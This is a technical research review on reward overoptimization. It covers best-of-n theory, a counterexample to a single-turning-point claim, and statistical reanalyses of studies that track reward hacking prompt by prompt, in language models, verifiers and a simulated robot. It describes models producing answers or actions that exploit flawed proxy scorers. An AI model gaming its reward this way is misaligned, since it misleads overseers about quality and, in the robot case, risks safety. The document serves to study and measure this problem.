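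The effect of extra draws also depends on the distribution of the proxy's errors. Gui and colleagues consider a proxy that equals a bounded true reward plus independent noise. Normal noise, which Gao and colleagues considered, never makes extra draws harmful. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, the true reward levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of the Student t distribution, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality, and the expected true reward falls back to that of a random answer.

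This last decline can be very slow. For a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the remaining advantage shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, n^(−1/ν) is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. In simulations up to n = 512, Gui and colleagues found a clear decline at every noise level they tried for ν between 2.5 and 6. They found no clear decline for ν = 30, although the theory predicts one eventually.

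Independent noise can't push a prompt's true quality below its starting point. A drop below that point requires errors that are larger on bad answers, and then even normally distributed noise is enough. In simulations where the noise grew as true quality fell, the most severe case left best-of-n worse than picking an answer at random. One proxy that failed had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so it ranked better answers above worse ones most of the time.

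For real models, the shape of the score distribution varies from prompt to prompt. Raman, Asi and Kale (2026), in *AdaBoN*, plotted the distributions of proxy rewards for many prompts and found them mostly smooth with a few modes and sometimes skewed. They got higher proxy rewards from the same total number of draws by giving some prompts a larger n than others, so prompts differ in how much the proxy reward can rise. They did not measure a gold reward, so their results do not show how much the quality of the responses falls.

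### How many times can a prompt's curve turn?

Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim about the expected curve for best-of-n and similar methods. Their theorem is that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. They distinguish four regimes: steady improvement, immediate decline, reward hacking (the true reward rises and then falls) and "reward grokking" (it falls and then rises). If the theorem holds, a developer could find the best n by finding the one point where the curve stops rising. Their HedgeTune algorithm does this using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

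To illustrate the hump, they drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They set the true reward equal to the proxy reward, except among the top-scoring answers, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. When this flaw was limited to the top 5% of answers, a tuned softer version of best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in expected true reward from n ≈ 50 onwards. At n = 50, ordinary best-of-n picks an answer from the top 5% in 92% of cases, so the value of n at which this advantage appears fits the exploit formula.

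As worded, however, the theorem is false. Let u be an answer's proxy quantile and x = −ln(1 − u), so that x = 5 marks the top 0.7% of answers and x = 10 the top 0.005%. Suppose the true reward, which is bounded and non-negative, is 0 below x = 5, 1 between 5 and 10, 0 between 10 and 15, and 1 above 15. The expected true reward under best-of-n then rises from about 0.01 at n = 1 to about 0.92 at ln n = 7.5, falls to about 0.08 at ln n = 12.5, and rises again to about 1.0 at ln n = 20, so the curve has two turning points.

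The last of these values needs almost 500 million draws, but a smaller version fits within the range that Gao and colleagues tested. With the boundaries at x = 2, 5 and 8, the expected true reward is 0.13 at n = 1, 0.80 at n = 33, 0.21 at n = 665 and 1.0 at n = 22,000. Slightly rounding the edges of the bands would change these numbers very little. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the better answers beyond it, and one who solved for the n where the slope is zero could choose the trough.

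The error is in one step of the proof. The slope of the curve at strength θ is an average of the true reward times a weight that is negative for low proxy quantiles and positive for high ones. Khalaf and colleagues apply a classical result, Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, which limits how often such an average can change sign as θ varies. The theorem requires the function being averaged to stay fixed, but here the weight depends on θ, and the quantile at which it changes sign moves as optimization gets stronger. Even if the function changes sign once at every θ, its average could be positive or negative. In the slides for their NeurIPS 2025 talk, Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim informally, asserting that for any "greedy" method the expected true reward "attains at most one extremum", again with no condition on the true reward.

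The condition that repairs the claim concerns the calibration curve Q(u), the mean true reward of answers at proxy quantile u. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does the best-of-n curve, apart from cases in which it only rises or only falls. Gui and colleagues prove this as part of a more general theorem, that the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than Q. They start from a formula for the value of one extra draw, in which each change in Q at quantile u counts with weight u^n(1 − u). For the banded reward this gives

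V(n + 1) − V(n) = u₁^n(1 − u₁) − u₂^n(1 − u₂) + u₃^n(1 − u₃),

where V(n) is the expected true reward and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the quantiles at the three boundaries. At small n the u₁ term is the largest. As n grows it shrinks fastest, so the u₂ term takes over, and finally the u₃ term. A relative of Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the positive roots of a polynomial by the sign changes in its coefficients, guarantees that the sum can't change sign more than twice. Best-of-n can smooth away turns in Q, but it can't create any.

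The link between the two curves also appears with real reward models. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When one of the models saw the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. With the questions included, its accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no statistically clear decline after that. The failure matched a change at the top of the calibration curve, where removing the questions took the model's highest-scoring 1% of answers from 5 points more accurate than average to 3 points less accurate. These are averages over 500 problems, so they don't show how abruptly accuracy changed on any one problem.

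The theorem holds for a single prompt and for a calibration curve averaged over many prompts, but a shape that holds for every prompt need not hold for the average. Suppose one prompt has a true reward of 1 only between x = 2 and x = 5, and another has a true reward of 1 only above x = 8. The first prompt's expected curve rises and then falls, and the second's only rises. Their average, which is half the curve of the smaller banded example, rises, falls and rises again, with values of about 0.06, 0.40, 0.11 and 0.50 at n = 1, 33, 665 and 22,000.

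## Records of individual prompts during optimization

In theory, some prompts could fail within a narrow range of optimization strength, while others decline over a range too wide to measure. Finding out which kind is common requires records of real prompts, but few exist because most papers on overoptimization publish only averages.

### One riddle, followed to n = 30,000

Gao and colleagues published one such record in an appendix. They gave a 1.2-billion-parameter model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to pick the best of n answers, at ten values of n. Across those ten values, the proxy picked seven different answers.

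| n | Answer picked (paraphrased, except the sponge) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100, 300 and 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
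| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls, while the gold reward rises, falls and rises again. The caption's statement that for individual questions "the gold scores do not follow as clean a trend" refers to this path.

From n = 10 to n = 1,000, the proxy reward on this prompt rose by 0.66 while the gold reward fell by 0.82. The gold reward then recovered, so the path turns twice and does not show a single flip into an exploit, as the picks in that range alone would suggest. Even where a prompt's expected curve has only one turn, as in the cases that Khalaf and colleagues describe, a realized path can turn as often as the pick changes.

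Much of this path is due to chance. The tornado answer stayed on top while the number of draws grew from 100 to 1,000, which happens one time in ten. With other draws, the trough might have been shorter or missing. The bore hole answer then replaced it with a proxy reward only 0.0035 higher but a gold reward 0.61 higher, so the proxy barely distinguished good answers from bad ones at the top of its range. The seven gold scores average 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. On this scale an ordinary answer scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so every pick lies within about half a standard deviation of an ordinary answer.

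The gold model also makes mistakes. It scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the usual answer to the riddle. This prompt recovered according to the gold model's scores, but a person marking the answers would probably say that the model was right by n = 10, wrong by n = 30 and never right again.

### 1,920 transitions in small models

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, followed 64 prompts through the training of small language models, about the size of GPT-2. The prompts came from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Most runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with KL penalties of various strengths. The "aggressive" runs had no KL penalty. Two variants subtracted an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from its score. Abahana compared these with models trained by supervised fine-tuning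 (imitating example answers) and by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

At each saved checkpoint, every prompt had one response, scored once by the proxy and once by each of two language model judges. By default the judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which both rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. Comparing each prompt's scores at successive checkpoints gave 1,920 transitions. Abahana called a transition reward hacking if the proxy score rose and the first judge's score fell, each by more than a tiny numerical tolerance.

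Under this rule, 14.45% of transitions in aggressive PPO counted as reward hacking, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.2% to 18.8%. The rate was about 11% with either uncertainty penalty, but the confidence intervals for the reductions include zero. The rate was zero in the supervised and direct preference runs, where most responses did not change.

Abahana mainly concludes that averages hide local failures. In 3 of 12 settings, the proxy score rose while the judge score fell on individual prompts, but never in the checkpoint averages. Across all settings, 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one hacking transition, and the worst had five. In one example, a model was asked about tax software. It first named H&R Block and TurboTax, but 200 steps later it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy score rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to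 4.

That answer did get worse, but a model that writes a somewhat different answer at every checkpoint will produce some transitions like this by chance. Abahana did not compare the results with chance, though the comparison can be made from the published counts. Both scores changed in only 448 of the 1,920 transitions, just one changed in 724, and neither changed in 748.

| | First judge's score fell | First judge's score rose |
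|---|---|---|
| Proxy score rose | 127 (reward hacking) | 100 |
| Proxy score fell | 99 | 122 |

If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, each cell would contain about 112 transitions, and counts at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The two scores moved in opposite directions in 249 of 448 transitions, about 2.4 standard errors more than half, so the proxy and the judge may disagree slightly more often than they agree. A proxy can disagree with a judge before training begins, so this would not be evidence that training made the answers worse.

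A more direct test compares the number of transitions in which the proxy rose and the judge fell with the number in which the proxy fell and the judge rose. Reversing the order of the checkpoints turns each kind into the other, so if training merely shuffled the answers, the two would be equally common. The counts are 127 and 122. Both scores rose in 100 transitions, and both fell in 99. The difference between 127 and 122 has a standard error of about 16, so the data leave room for perhaps 35 genuine cases among the 127 but give no evidence of any. Even in aggressive PPO, the corresponding counts were 37 and 30.

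*Better Call Reward* (2026) compares a model's answers to 320 held-out legal questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Random changes would have split about evenly, so the decline is real. But with only two time points per question, the comparison can't show whether the 141 failures were sudden.

The hidden failures are also consistent with chance. Abahana's two main examples are PPO settings with KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.03. The first had 19 hacking transitions and 19 reverse transitions, and the second had 12 hacking and 9 reverse. The third setting in which averages hid the hacking had only one hacking transition. If each transition has a 9% chance of looking like hacking, a checkpoint comparison across 64 prompts will contain at least one such case more than 99% of the time, regardless of how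 the average changes.

The repeated failures also don't show that hacking was concentrated on a subset of vulnerable prompts. If the hacking transitions had fallen on prompts at random, at the rate observed in each setting, about 39 prompts would have had more than one, and 38 did. Two or three prompts would have had five or more. This calculation is only approximate because it treats successive transitions as independent, although they share a checkpoint.

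Abahana also trained a classifier to predict hacking from the scores and other features recorded before each transition. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.821, meaning that it ranked a random hacking transition above a random other one 82.1% of the time. Abahana takes this as a sign that some failures are predictable in advance. But the best possible classifier would also have a ROC-AUC of 0.821 on pure noise, where the proxy and judge scores at each checkpoint are independent random draws. In such data, a prompt with a high judge score and a low proxy score is likely to "hack" next because ordinary scores tend to follow extreme ones. The match to three decimals is a coincidence, since real scores have ties and the settings differ. But the fitted classifier had the same pattern, with its largest weight on a high previous judge score and some weight on a low previous proxy score.

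Many of the hacking transitions were small. When Abahana required both scores to change by at least 0.2, the count fell from 127 to 86 for individual prompts and from 4 to 0 for the checkpoint averages. The judges mostly gave whole-number scores, so the stricter rule probably removed cases in which the proxy had barely risen. It excluded the tax software example, where the proxy rose by 0.177.

Erratic judging probably doesn't explain the drops in the judge's score, because the second judge's score moved in the opposite direction to the first's in only 15 of the 127 cases. The answers more likely got worse in those transitions, while about as many other answers got better. Abahana lists the small models, the single judgement per answer and the lack of repeated training runs as limitations.

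The stored scores are in a public repository, so someone could test for flips directly. A prompt's judge score should stay low at later checkpoints after a real flip but tend to recover after a chance drop.

### Outliers in a reward model's internal space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for hacked responses without using a gold reward. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training encourages the vectors to predict human preferences and penalizes any other information they carry. The vectors for the original model's responses form a cluster. If optimization produces a new type of response, its vector should fall outside that cluster.

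For each response from the optimized model, Miao and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the response lies from the centre of the cloud of the original model's responses, relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. If the cloud is normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value, the probability that a response from the original model would lie at least as far out. They flag responses with a p-value below 0.01 and use the flagged share to measure how severe the hacking is.

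The tests covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. During training against an ordinary reward model, the flagged share started low and then rose sharply. It stayed low during training against InfoRM, and was lowest when the training also penalized distance from the original cloud.

The flagged share can't start at zero, because the test is designed to flag about 1% of the original model's own responses. The true starting level may be higher, because Miao and colleagues filter out extreme responses to bring the cloud closer to a normal distribution, which also makes it look narrower than it is. Running the test on a second batch of responses from the original model would measure this baseline directly.

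A response could also be far from the cloud because it is much better than anything the original model wrote. To check whether outliers were hacked, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label responses as hacked if they were highly repetitive, refused harmless requests out of excessive caution or strayed far from the question. The labelled responses lay far outside the cloud, while the optimized model's other responses overlapped with it. The evidence for this agreement is mostly visual, and the main results give no error rates for the flag. The method also depends on InfoRM's own space, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's space were not a reliable sign of hacking.

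The labelled responses formed a separate group instead of the far end of a continuous spread, which supports the view that an exploit is a distinct type of response. This doesn't show whether individual prompts switch suddenly from normal responses to exploits, because the measure pools responses across prompts. If it flags 30% of responses, the model may be producing exploits every time on 30% of prompts, or 30% of the time on every prompt.

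The sharp rise in the flagged share is also inconclusive, because a fixed cutoff can make steady movement look sudden. Suppose every response drifts steadily in the same direction and by the same amount, so that their 128-dimensional distribution moves without changing shape. The test flags about 4% of responses after a shift of 3 standard deviations, about 40% after 6, and about 96% after 9. A shift of about half a standard deviation in each dimension is enough to produce a total shift of 6. The separate group of labelled responses is evidence against such a uniform drift in the real models, but the timing of the rise is not.

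An earlier version of the method had a similar problem. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grouped the optimized model's responses into clusters and added up the clusters' distances from the original responses, weighted by cluster size. With an ordinary reward model, this index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, forms a cluster only where enough points lie close together, so a slowly growing group of exploits could add nothing to the index until the group was large enough to form a cluster.

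Miao and colleagues found more hacking on prompts from the harmlessness dataset, which tests how a model handles sensitive requests, than on ordinary requests for help. By their measures, InfoRM eliminated hacking on the helpfulness prompts but did not fully eliminate it on the harmlessness prompts. So flip thresholds, if they exist, probably differ between these groups, and an average over both would combine a group that fails early with one that fails late or never.

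### What an adequate test needs

The records mainly need several responses to each prompt at each optimization strength. With only one response per prompt, scored as either normal or hacked, every prompt that fails appears to fail suddenly. With eight responses, a prompt that produces exploits half the time will look completely normal or completely hacked only once in 128 tries. So if nearly all prompts are at one extreme or the other when the average is halfway down, individual prompts are switching suddenly from normal to hacked.

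*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a design of this size, with eight responses to each of 200 prompts from each of four models. It also gives the formula that separates real differences between prompts from sampling noise. Let p be a prompt's true share of hacked responses, and K the number of responses sampled. The variance of the measured shares across prompts is then

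Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K.

If every prompt has a true share of 50%, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25/8, or about 0.03. If half of the prompts have flipped completely, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0. The average is 50% in both cases, but the variance is eight times larger in the second.

Each repetition of best-of-n needs n new responses, so eight repetitions at n = 1,000 for 200 prompts would take 1.6 million responses. Drawing subsets from one pool would take far fewer, but the subsets would share the same lucky and unlucky draws.

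The test also needs a noise baseline, obtained by evaluating an unchanged model twice. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports this check for averages. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint differed by 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. Results on single prompts will vary far more. For Abahana's experiment, the baseline would be the number of "hacking" transitions between two sets of responses from the same checkpoint. Only transitions beyond that number would count as an effect of training.

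The next step is to compare a sudden model of each prompt with a smooth one. The sudden model has to suit the optimizer, and a vertical step doesn't suit best-of-n, where even the sharpest flip takes a 22-fold increase in n. A better approach is to fit each prompt with a curve that has its own midpoint and width, and to allow for prompts that never fail. The widths can then be compared with the spread of the midpoints. If each flip takes 3 nats of log n and the midpoints are spread evenly over 10 nats, only about 30% of prompts will be partway through a flip at any n in the middle of that range. If the widths are as large as the spread, the average describes most prompts fairly well. Because a more flexible curve always fits the existing data at least as well, the models should be judged on how well they predict held-out responses.

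Prompts that seem especially prone to failure need to be measured again on new data, because the worst of many noisy results reflect bad luck as well as real weakness. The best results are inflated by good luck in the same way. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an automated search for better instructions raised a research agent's score from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 tasks used to choose the winner. The study then scored the original and winning instructions on 500 held-out tasks. Research on overoptimization could likewise identify vulnerable prompts from one set of responses and measure them on another. If the prompts Abahana found to fail repeatedly are truly vulnerable, they should fail more often than the rest in the new set.

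The same problem affects the search for flip thresholds. Lining prompts up at their largest drops and averaging them will produce a sudden fall even from pure noise. If a prompt's scores at six checkpoints are independent random numbers, its largest drop between neighbouring checkpoints averages more than 1.6 standard deviations. To avoid this, an experimenter can use half of the responses to locate the drop and the other half to measure its size.

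In reinforcement learning, the whole experiment also needs repeating. All the prompts in one training run share the same model, so testing more prompts can't show how another run would turn out. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this point about comparisons of reward functions, where results differed more between runs of the same method than between methods. Repeated runs would also show whether a prompt's flip threshold is stable. If a prompt flips at step 300 in one run and step 900 in another, and the order in which prompts flip also changes, the threshold depends more on the run than on the prompt.

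No published study of overoptimization seems to meet all of these conditions. The closest dataset may be the one behind *SimHack* (2026), which covers 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and records the responses, rewards and detected hacking at every step. The paper dates the onset of hacking for each run, not for each prompt. It finds that a model's initial tendency to hack isn't enough to predict the onset, which also depends on the training recipe and on chance. Its simulator can identify high-risk training prompts, and in new training runs, following its recommendations about prompts and their order delayed hacking by 96.6%. This is some evidence that the choice of prompts affects when hacking starts. The planned release of the data would allow a prompt-by-prompt analysis.

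Other studies have also dated or classified the onset of hacking for whole runs rather than individual prompts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reproducible rule for finding the onset. The rule finds the earliest step at which the reward gap and the frequency of a known shortcut among high-scoring responses both pass their thresholds. It repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most common step. Five authors checked the results in a blinded audit. The same rule could work on a single prompt if there were enough responses at each step.

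*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classifies hacking in reinforcement learning agents as emerging gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. These figures describe agents during training, so an agent whose hacking emerges gradually could still be switching suddenly to hacking in one situation after another.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the report on an AI system that finds and repairs software vulnerabilities, plots reward curves for single tasks. During reinforcement learning, a group of agents attempted each task, and each curve shows the group's mean reward over time. The mean usually rose in discrete jumps, and on some tasks it stayed at zero for long periods. The report attributes the jumps to the model learning to retrieve a crucial file, which makes the later steps much easier. Because each point averages several attempts,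 the jumps are less likely to come from one lucky response. They are improvements rather than exploits, but they suggest that a model's behaviour on a single task can change abruptly during training.

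## Controlled experiments with a deliberately flawed scorer

An experimenter who builds a known flaw into a scorer can measure the gold reward by running the same scorer without the flaw. The most detailed experiment of this kind uses a simulated robot instead of a chatbot. As optimization gets stronger, its average results improve slightly, but results on some individual tasks appear to collapse.

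### A robot that picks among simulated actions

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model proposes N candidate movements, and a physics simulator predicts where each would lead over the next five control steps. The simulator scores each candidate on safety and task progress, weighted equally. The robot carries out the top-scoring candidate and then repeats the process, for up to 200 steps. One episode therefore includes up to 40 successive best-of-N choices.

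The experiment covered 60 task cases (20 tasks at three levels of difficulty), with N from 1 to 75 and ten episodes per case at each N. Khattar and colleagues built three flawed versions of the scorer. One added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot always moved in the accurate simulator, which also supplied the gold reward.

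An episode counts as a safe completion if the robot finishes the task without breaking any safety constraint. The last column of the table gives the probability, from a one-sided exact test, of a drop in safe completion at least as large as the one observed if N had no effect.

| Setting | Episodes at each N | N | Safe completion | Violations | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, accurate scorer | 600 | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% | |
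| All cases, flawed scorers pooled | 600 → 1,800 | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% | |
| Soda handover, position errors | 10 | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 0.07 |
| Banana placement, weak response | 10 | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 0.08 |
| Frypan placement, position errors | 10 | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.50 |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level, strong response | 50 | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 0.02 |
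| Human safety, hardest level, strong response | 50 | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 0.12 |

With the flawed scorers, the pooled average shows no overoptimization. Safe completion rises by about half as much as with the accurate scorer, and violations fall by about a fifth as much. But the soda and banana rows look like rare, severe failures that don't show up in the average.

### The problem with picking out the worst tasks

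Khattar and colleagues write that they chose these groups and tasks after seeing the results, because these groups and tasks showed more of the effect. Successes in the soda task fell from five out of ten to one out of ten, and violations in the banana task rose from four out of ten to eight out of ten. Neither change would be firm evidence even if they had chosen the tasks in advance.

They also compared different values of N in different rows. Suppose a task's true success rate is 50% at every N. With ten episodes at each of the five values from 5 to 75, its measured rate will fall by at least 40 points between some pair of values about one time in three. The experiment contains 180 such curves, one for each combination of a case and a flawed scorer. If only 30 had a true rate near 50%, about ten would show a fall like the soda task's by chance.

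The fall in the obstacle group is less likely to be pure chance, but it is probably exaggerated. If an episode fails whenever the robot picks an exploit, the share of episodes without an exploit shrinks exponentially with N. A success rate of 34% at N = 30 could then fall no lower than 0.34^(50/30), or 17%, at N = 50, and only if every episode would otherwise have succeeded. If half would otherwise have succeeded, which is about the accurate scorer's rate over all cases, the expected rate is 26%. The measured rate was 14%, and it partly recovered at N = 75. This pattern was weaker when Khattar and colleagues compared 18 episodes per case instead of ten.

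The decline in the human safety group held up better. With 18 episodes per case, safe completion fell from 77% to 64% with the flawed scorer but stayed above 80% with the accurate one. If the 18 include the original ten, as the description suggests, successes in the eight new episodes per case fell from 28 out of 40 to 23, a drop of about 12 points, which is as large as the original one. However, the mean proxy reward in this group also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. A fall in both rewards doesn't meet the definition of overoptimization, although the comparison is imperfect because the robot reached different states at different N.

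The frypan result is also too strong for the selection to explain, but it isn't a flip, because the flaw in the scorer prevented any improvement that could later be lost. Safe completion stayed near zero at every N with position errors and reached 100% with the accurate scorer. Ten successes against none would occur by chance about once in 185,000 comparisons. As N rose from 5 to 75, the proxy reward increased from 0.119 to 0.196 while the gold reward stayed close to zero.

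The clearest result comes from comparing the scorers at N = 75 without selecting tasks. The violation rate was 9.1% with the flawed scorers and 4.5% with the accurate one, a difference of about four standard errors. The flaws therefore removed most of the safety benefit of searching. The small improvements from N = 1 to N = 75 with the flawed scorers are within sampling noise, so the data can't show whether the pooled average rose.

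Choosing a group for its bad results can also make a remedy look better than it is. When Khattar and colleagues adjusted the weights on safety and progress, safe completion in the human safety group at N = 75 rose from 34 of 50 episodes to 43. Over the 57 cases they had not used to fit the weights, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% with the same scorer, and it fell from 54.2% to 48.8% with the scorer that made the arm respond too weakly.

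### Unsafe actions that the scorer missed

Individual decisions give better evidence for the mechanism. The robot can pick an unsafe action for two reasons. The scorer may predict the violation but give the action enough credit for progress to outweigh it, which can happen even when the scorer is accurate. Or the scorer may fail to predict the violation. Khattar and colleagues call the second case a "missed unsafe choice", and only scorer error can cause it.

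To count missed unsafe choices, they took the saved decisions from episodes run at N = 75 with position errors, covering the 40 cases at the two easier levels. At each decision they kept only the first N candidates, discarded those the scorer predicted to be unsafe, and picked the one with the most predicted progress. Any unsafe action picked this way is therefore one the scorer failed to flag. This happened in 95 decisions at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75.

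The count is convincing because the robot's situation, the candidates and the scorer's errors are the same in each comparison, and only the number of candidates changes. The count also includes every task in the two levels. Missed choices also rose with N for the other two flawed scorers, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, although these counts came from separate episodes at each N.

The rule makes no choice when the scorer predicts that every candidate is unsafe. This happened at 268 decisions with N = 5 and at none with N = 75, and the counts exclude them. Some of the 66 additional missed choices may therefore come from situations where a small pool would have made the robot stop. In those cases the larger pool still caused the error, by including a candidate that the scorer wrongly passed, but it did not replace a good action with a bad one. Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping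 would have been safe.

The increase is also gradual. If unsafe actions that fool the scorer were rare and always won, a 15-fold increase in N would multiply the missed choices by nearly 15, but they rose by a factor of 1.7. The 60 cases produced about 20,000 saved decisions, so the 40 cases probably produced about 13,000, and the missed choices rose from roughly 0.7% of them to 1.2%. More search finds more of the scorer's errors, but these results are not evidence that particular tasks switch suddenly from safe to unsafe.

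### When answers are only right or wrong

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported a peak of this kind before Gao and colleagues published their curves. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to predict whether an answer to a grade-school maths problem was correct, then used this verifier for best-of-n sampling on the test problems. Accuracy improved up to about n = 400 and then declined, which they attributed to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

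Each answer in this test is either right or wrong, so in the observed results a problem that goes from right to wrong does so suddenly. The fall in average accuracy reflects the number of problems that went from right to wrong minus the number that went the other way. The test set had about 1,000 problems, so each percentage point of accuracy lost is a net loss of about ten problems.

The expected curve for each problem can still fall gradually, as it does for any rare exploit under best-of-n. If the model writes a top-scoring wrong answer once in 10,000 tries on every problem, the verifier picks it on 4% of problems with 400 answers per problem and on 27% with 3,200, and a second run would fail on a mostly different set of problems. The average would be the same if 27% of the problems failed every time and the rest never did. Cobbe and colleagues published only averages, which can't distinguish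 these cases.

Their experiments with voting give limited evidence about why some problems were lost at large n. Instead of taking the top answer, they let several of the highest-ranked answers vote on the final result. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 answers and about 30 with 3,200. Voting helps when a wrong answer ranks first but right answers are still common just below it. At least some of the problems were therefore probably lost because a few wrong answers ranked above many correct ones.

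### Scorers that only accept or reject

Many verifiers for code and maths give no ranking. They accept or reject each answer, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact success rate for a single problem in this case. Let s be the probability that an answer is accepted and a the probability that it is both accepted and correct. With N answers, the success rate is

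(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Since a/s doesn't depend on N, more answers can never lower a problem's success rate. A decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw requires a scorer that ranks answers. With ranking, the success rate at large N approaches the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers, which may be lower than that of accepted answers in general.

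*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with accept-or-reject verdicts on grade-school maths. With 32 answers per problem, a perfect verifier gave 77% accuracy. Flipping 10% of its verdicts at random reduced this to 53%, flipping 30% to 29%, and flipping half to 21%, the accuracy of a single unselected answer. These errors removed the benefit of searching but did not push accuracy below that baseline. Iyengar's formula gives the same result for each problem, because flipping fewer than half the verdicts at random leaves accepted answers at least as accurate as the rest.

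An average can still rise and then fall with this kind of scorer if wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran that program on a much larger set of tests. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the standard tests received a fixed penalty, and finding no passing program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models they tested, even with no penalty for computation.

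In this setup, the average score can rise and then fall with more attempts even though no single task's expected score does. As an invented example, suppose half the tasks are easy, and programs for them pass the tests 60% of the time. Of those that pass, 98% are correct. On the hard tasks, only 5% of programs pass, and 40% of those are correct. With a penalty of 4, a passing program is worth +0.90 on average on an easy task and −2.0 on a hard one. Each additional attempt therefore raises the expected score on easy tasks and lowers it on hard ones. The gains on easy tasks level off sooner than the losses on hard ones, so the average rises from 0.22 with one attempt to 0.28 with two, then falls to 0.22 with five and 0.05 with ten.

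Stroebl and colleagues explain their measurements the same way. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts because the easy tasks were already solved, leaving harder ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a similar argument about maths problems, and tests it by having human experts recheck the passing answers, with prompts grouped by the number of attempts before an answer passed.

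Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 tasks in one benchmark and 128 of 321 in the other, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the standard tests were correct. The link between a model's ability and its rate of false passes was stronger on these tasks, though selecting tasks with many false passes would probably strengthen it anyway.

### Results problem by problem

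Yano and colleagues used real reward models to score a published dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. With the smallest reward model, accuracy over all pairs rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. In a subset labelled as reward hacking cases, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. They don't say how they chose this subset, but its curve is some evidence of the rule they used.

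| n | Accuracy in the subset | 16.8% × (1 − n/10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| 1,024 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2,048 | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| 4,096 | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| 8,192 | 3.7% | 3.0% |

The last column is the probability that a random subset of n answers leaves out one particular answer from a pool of 10,000, multiplied by a constant fitted to the data. We would expect this close match if Yano and colleagues had selected problems where the highest-scoring answer in the whole pool was wrong. Accuracy on such problems must fall towards zero as n approaches the size of the pool. With a new pool, a different answer would score highest on many of these problems, and some of the decline would disappear. Accuracy for the other three reward models in the table also falls most steeply at the largest n.

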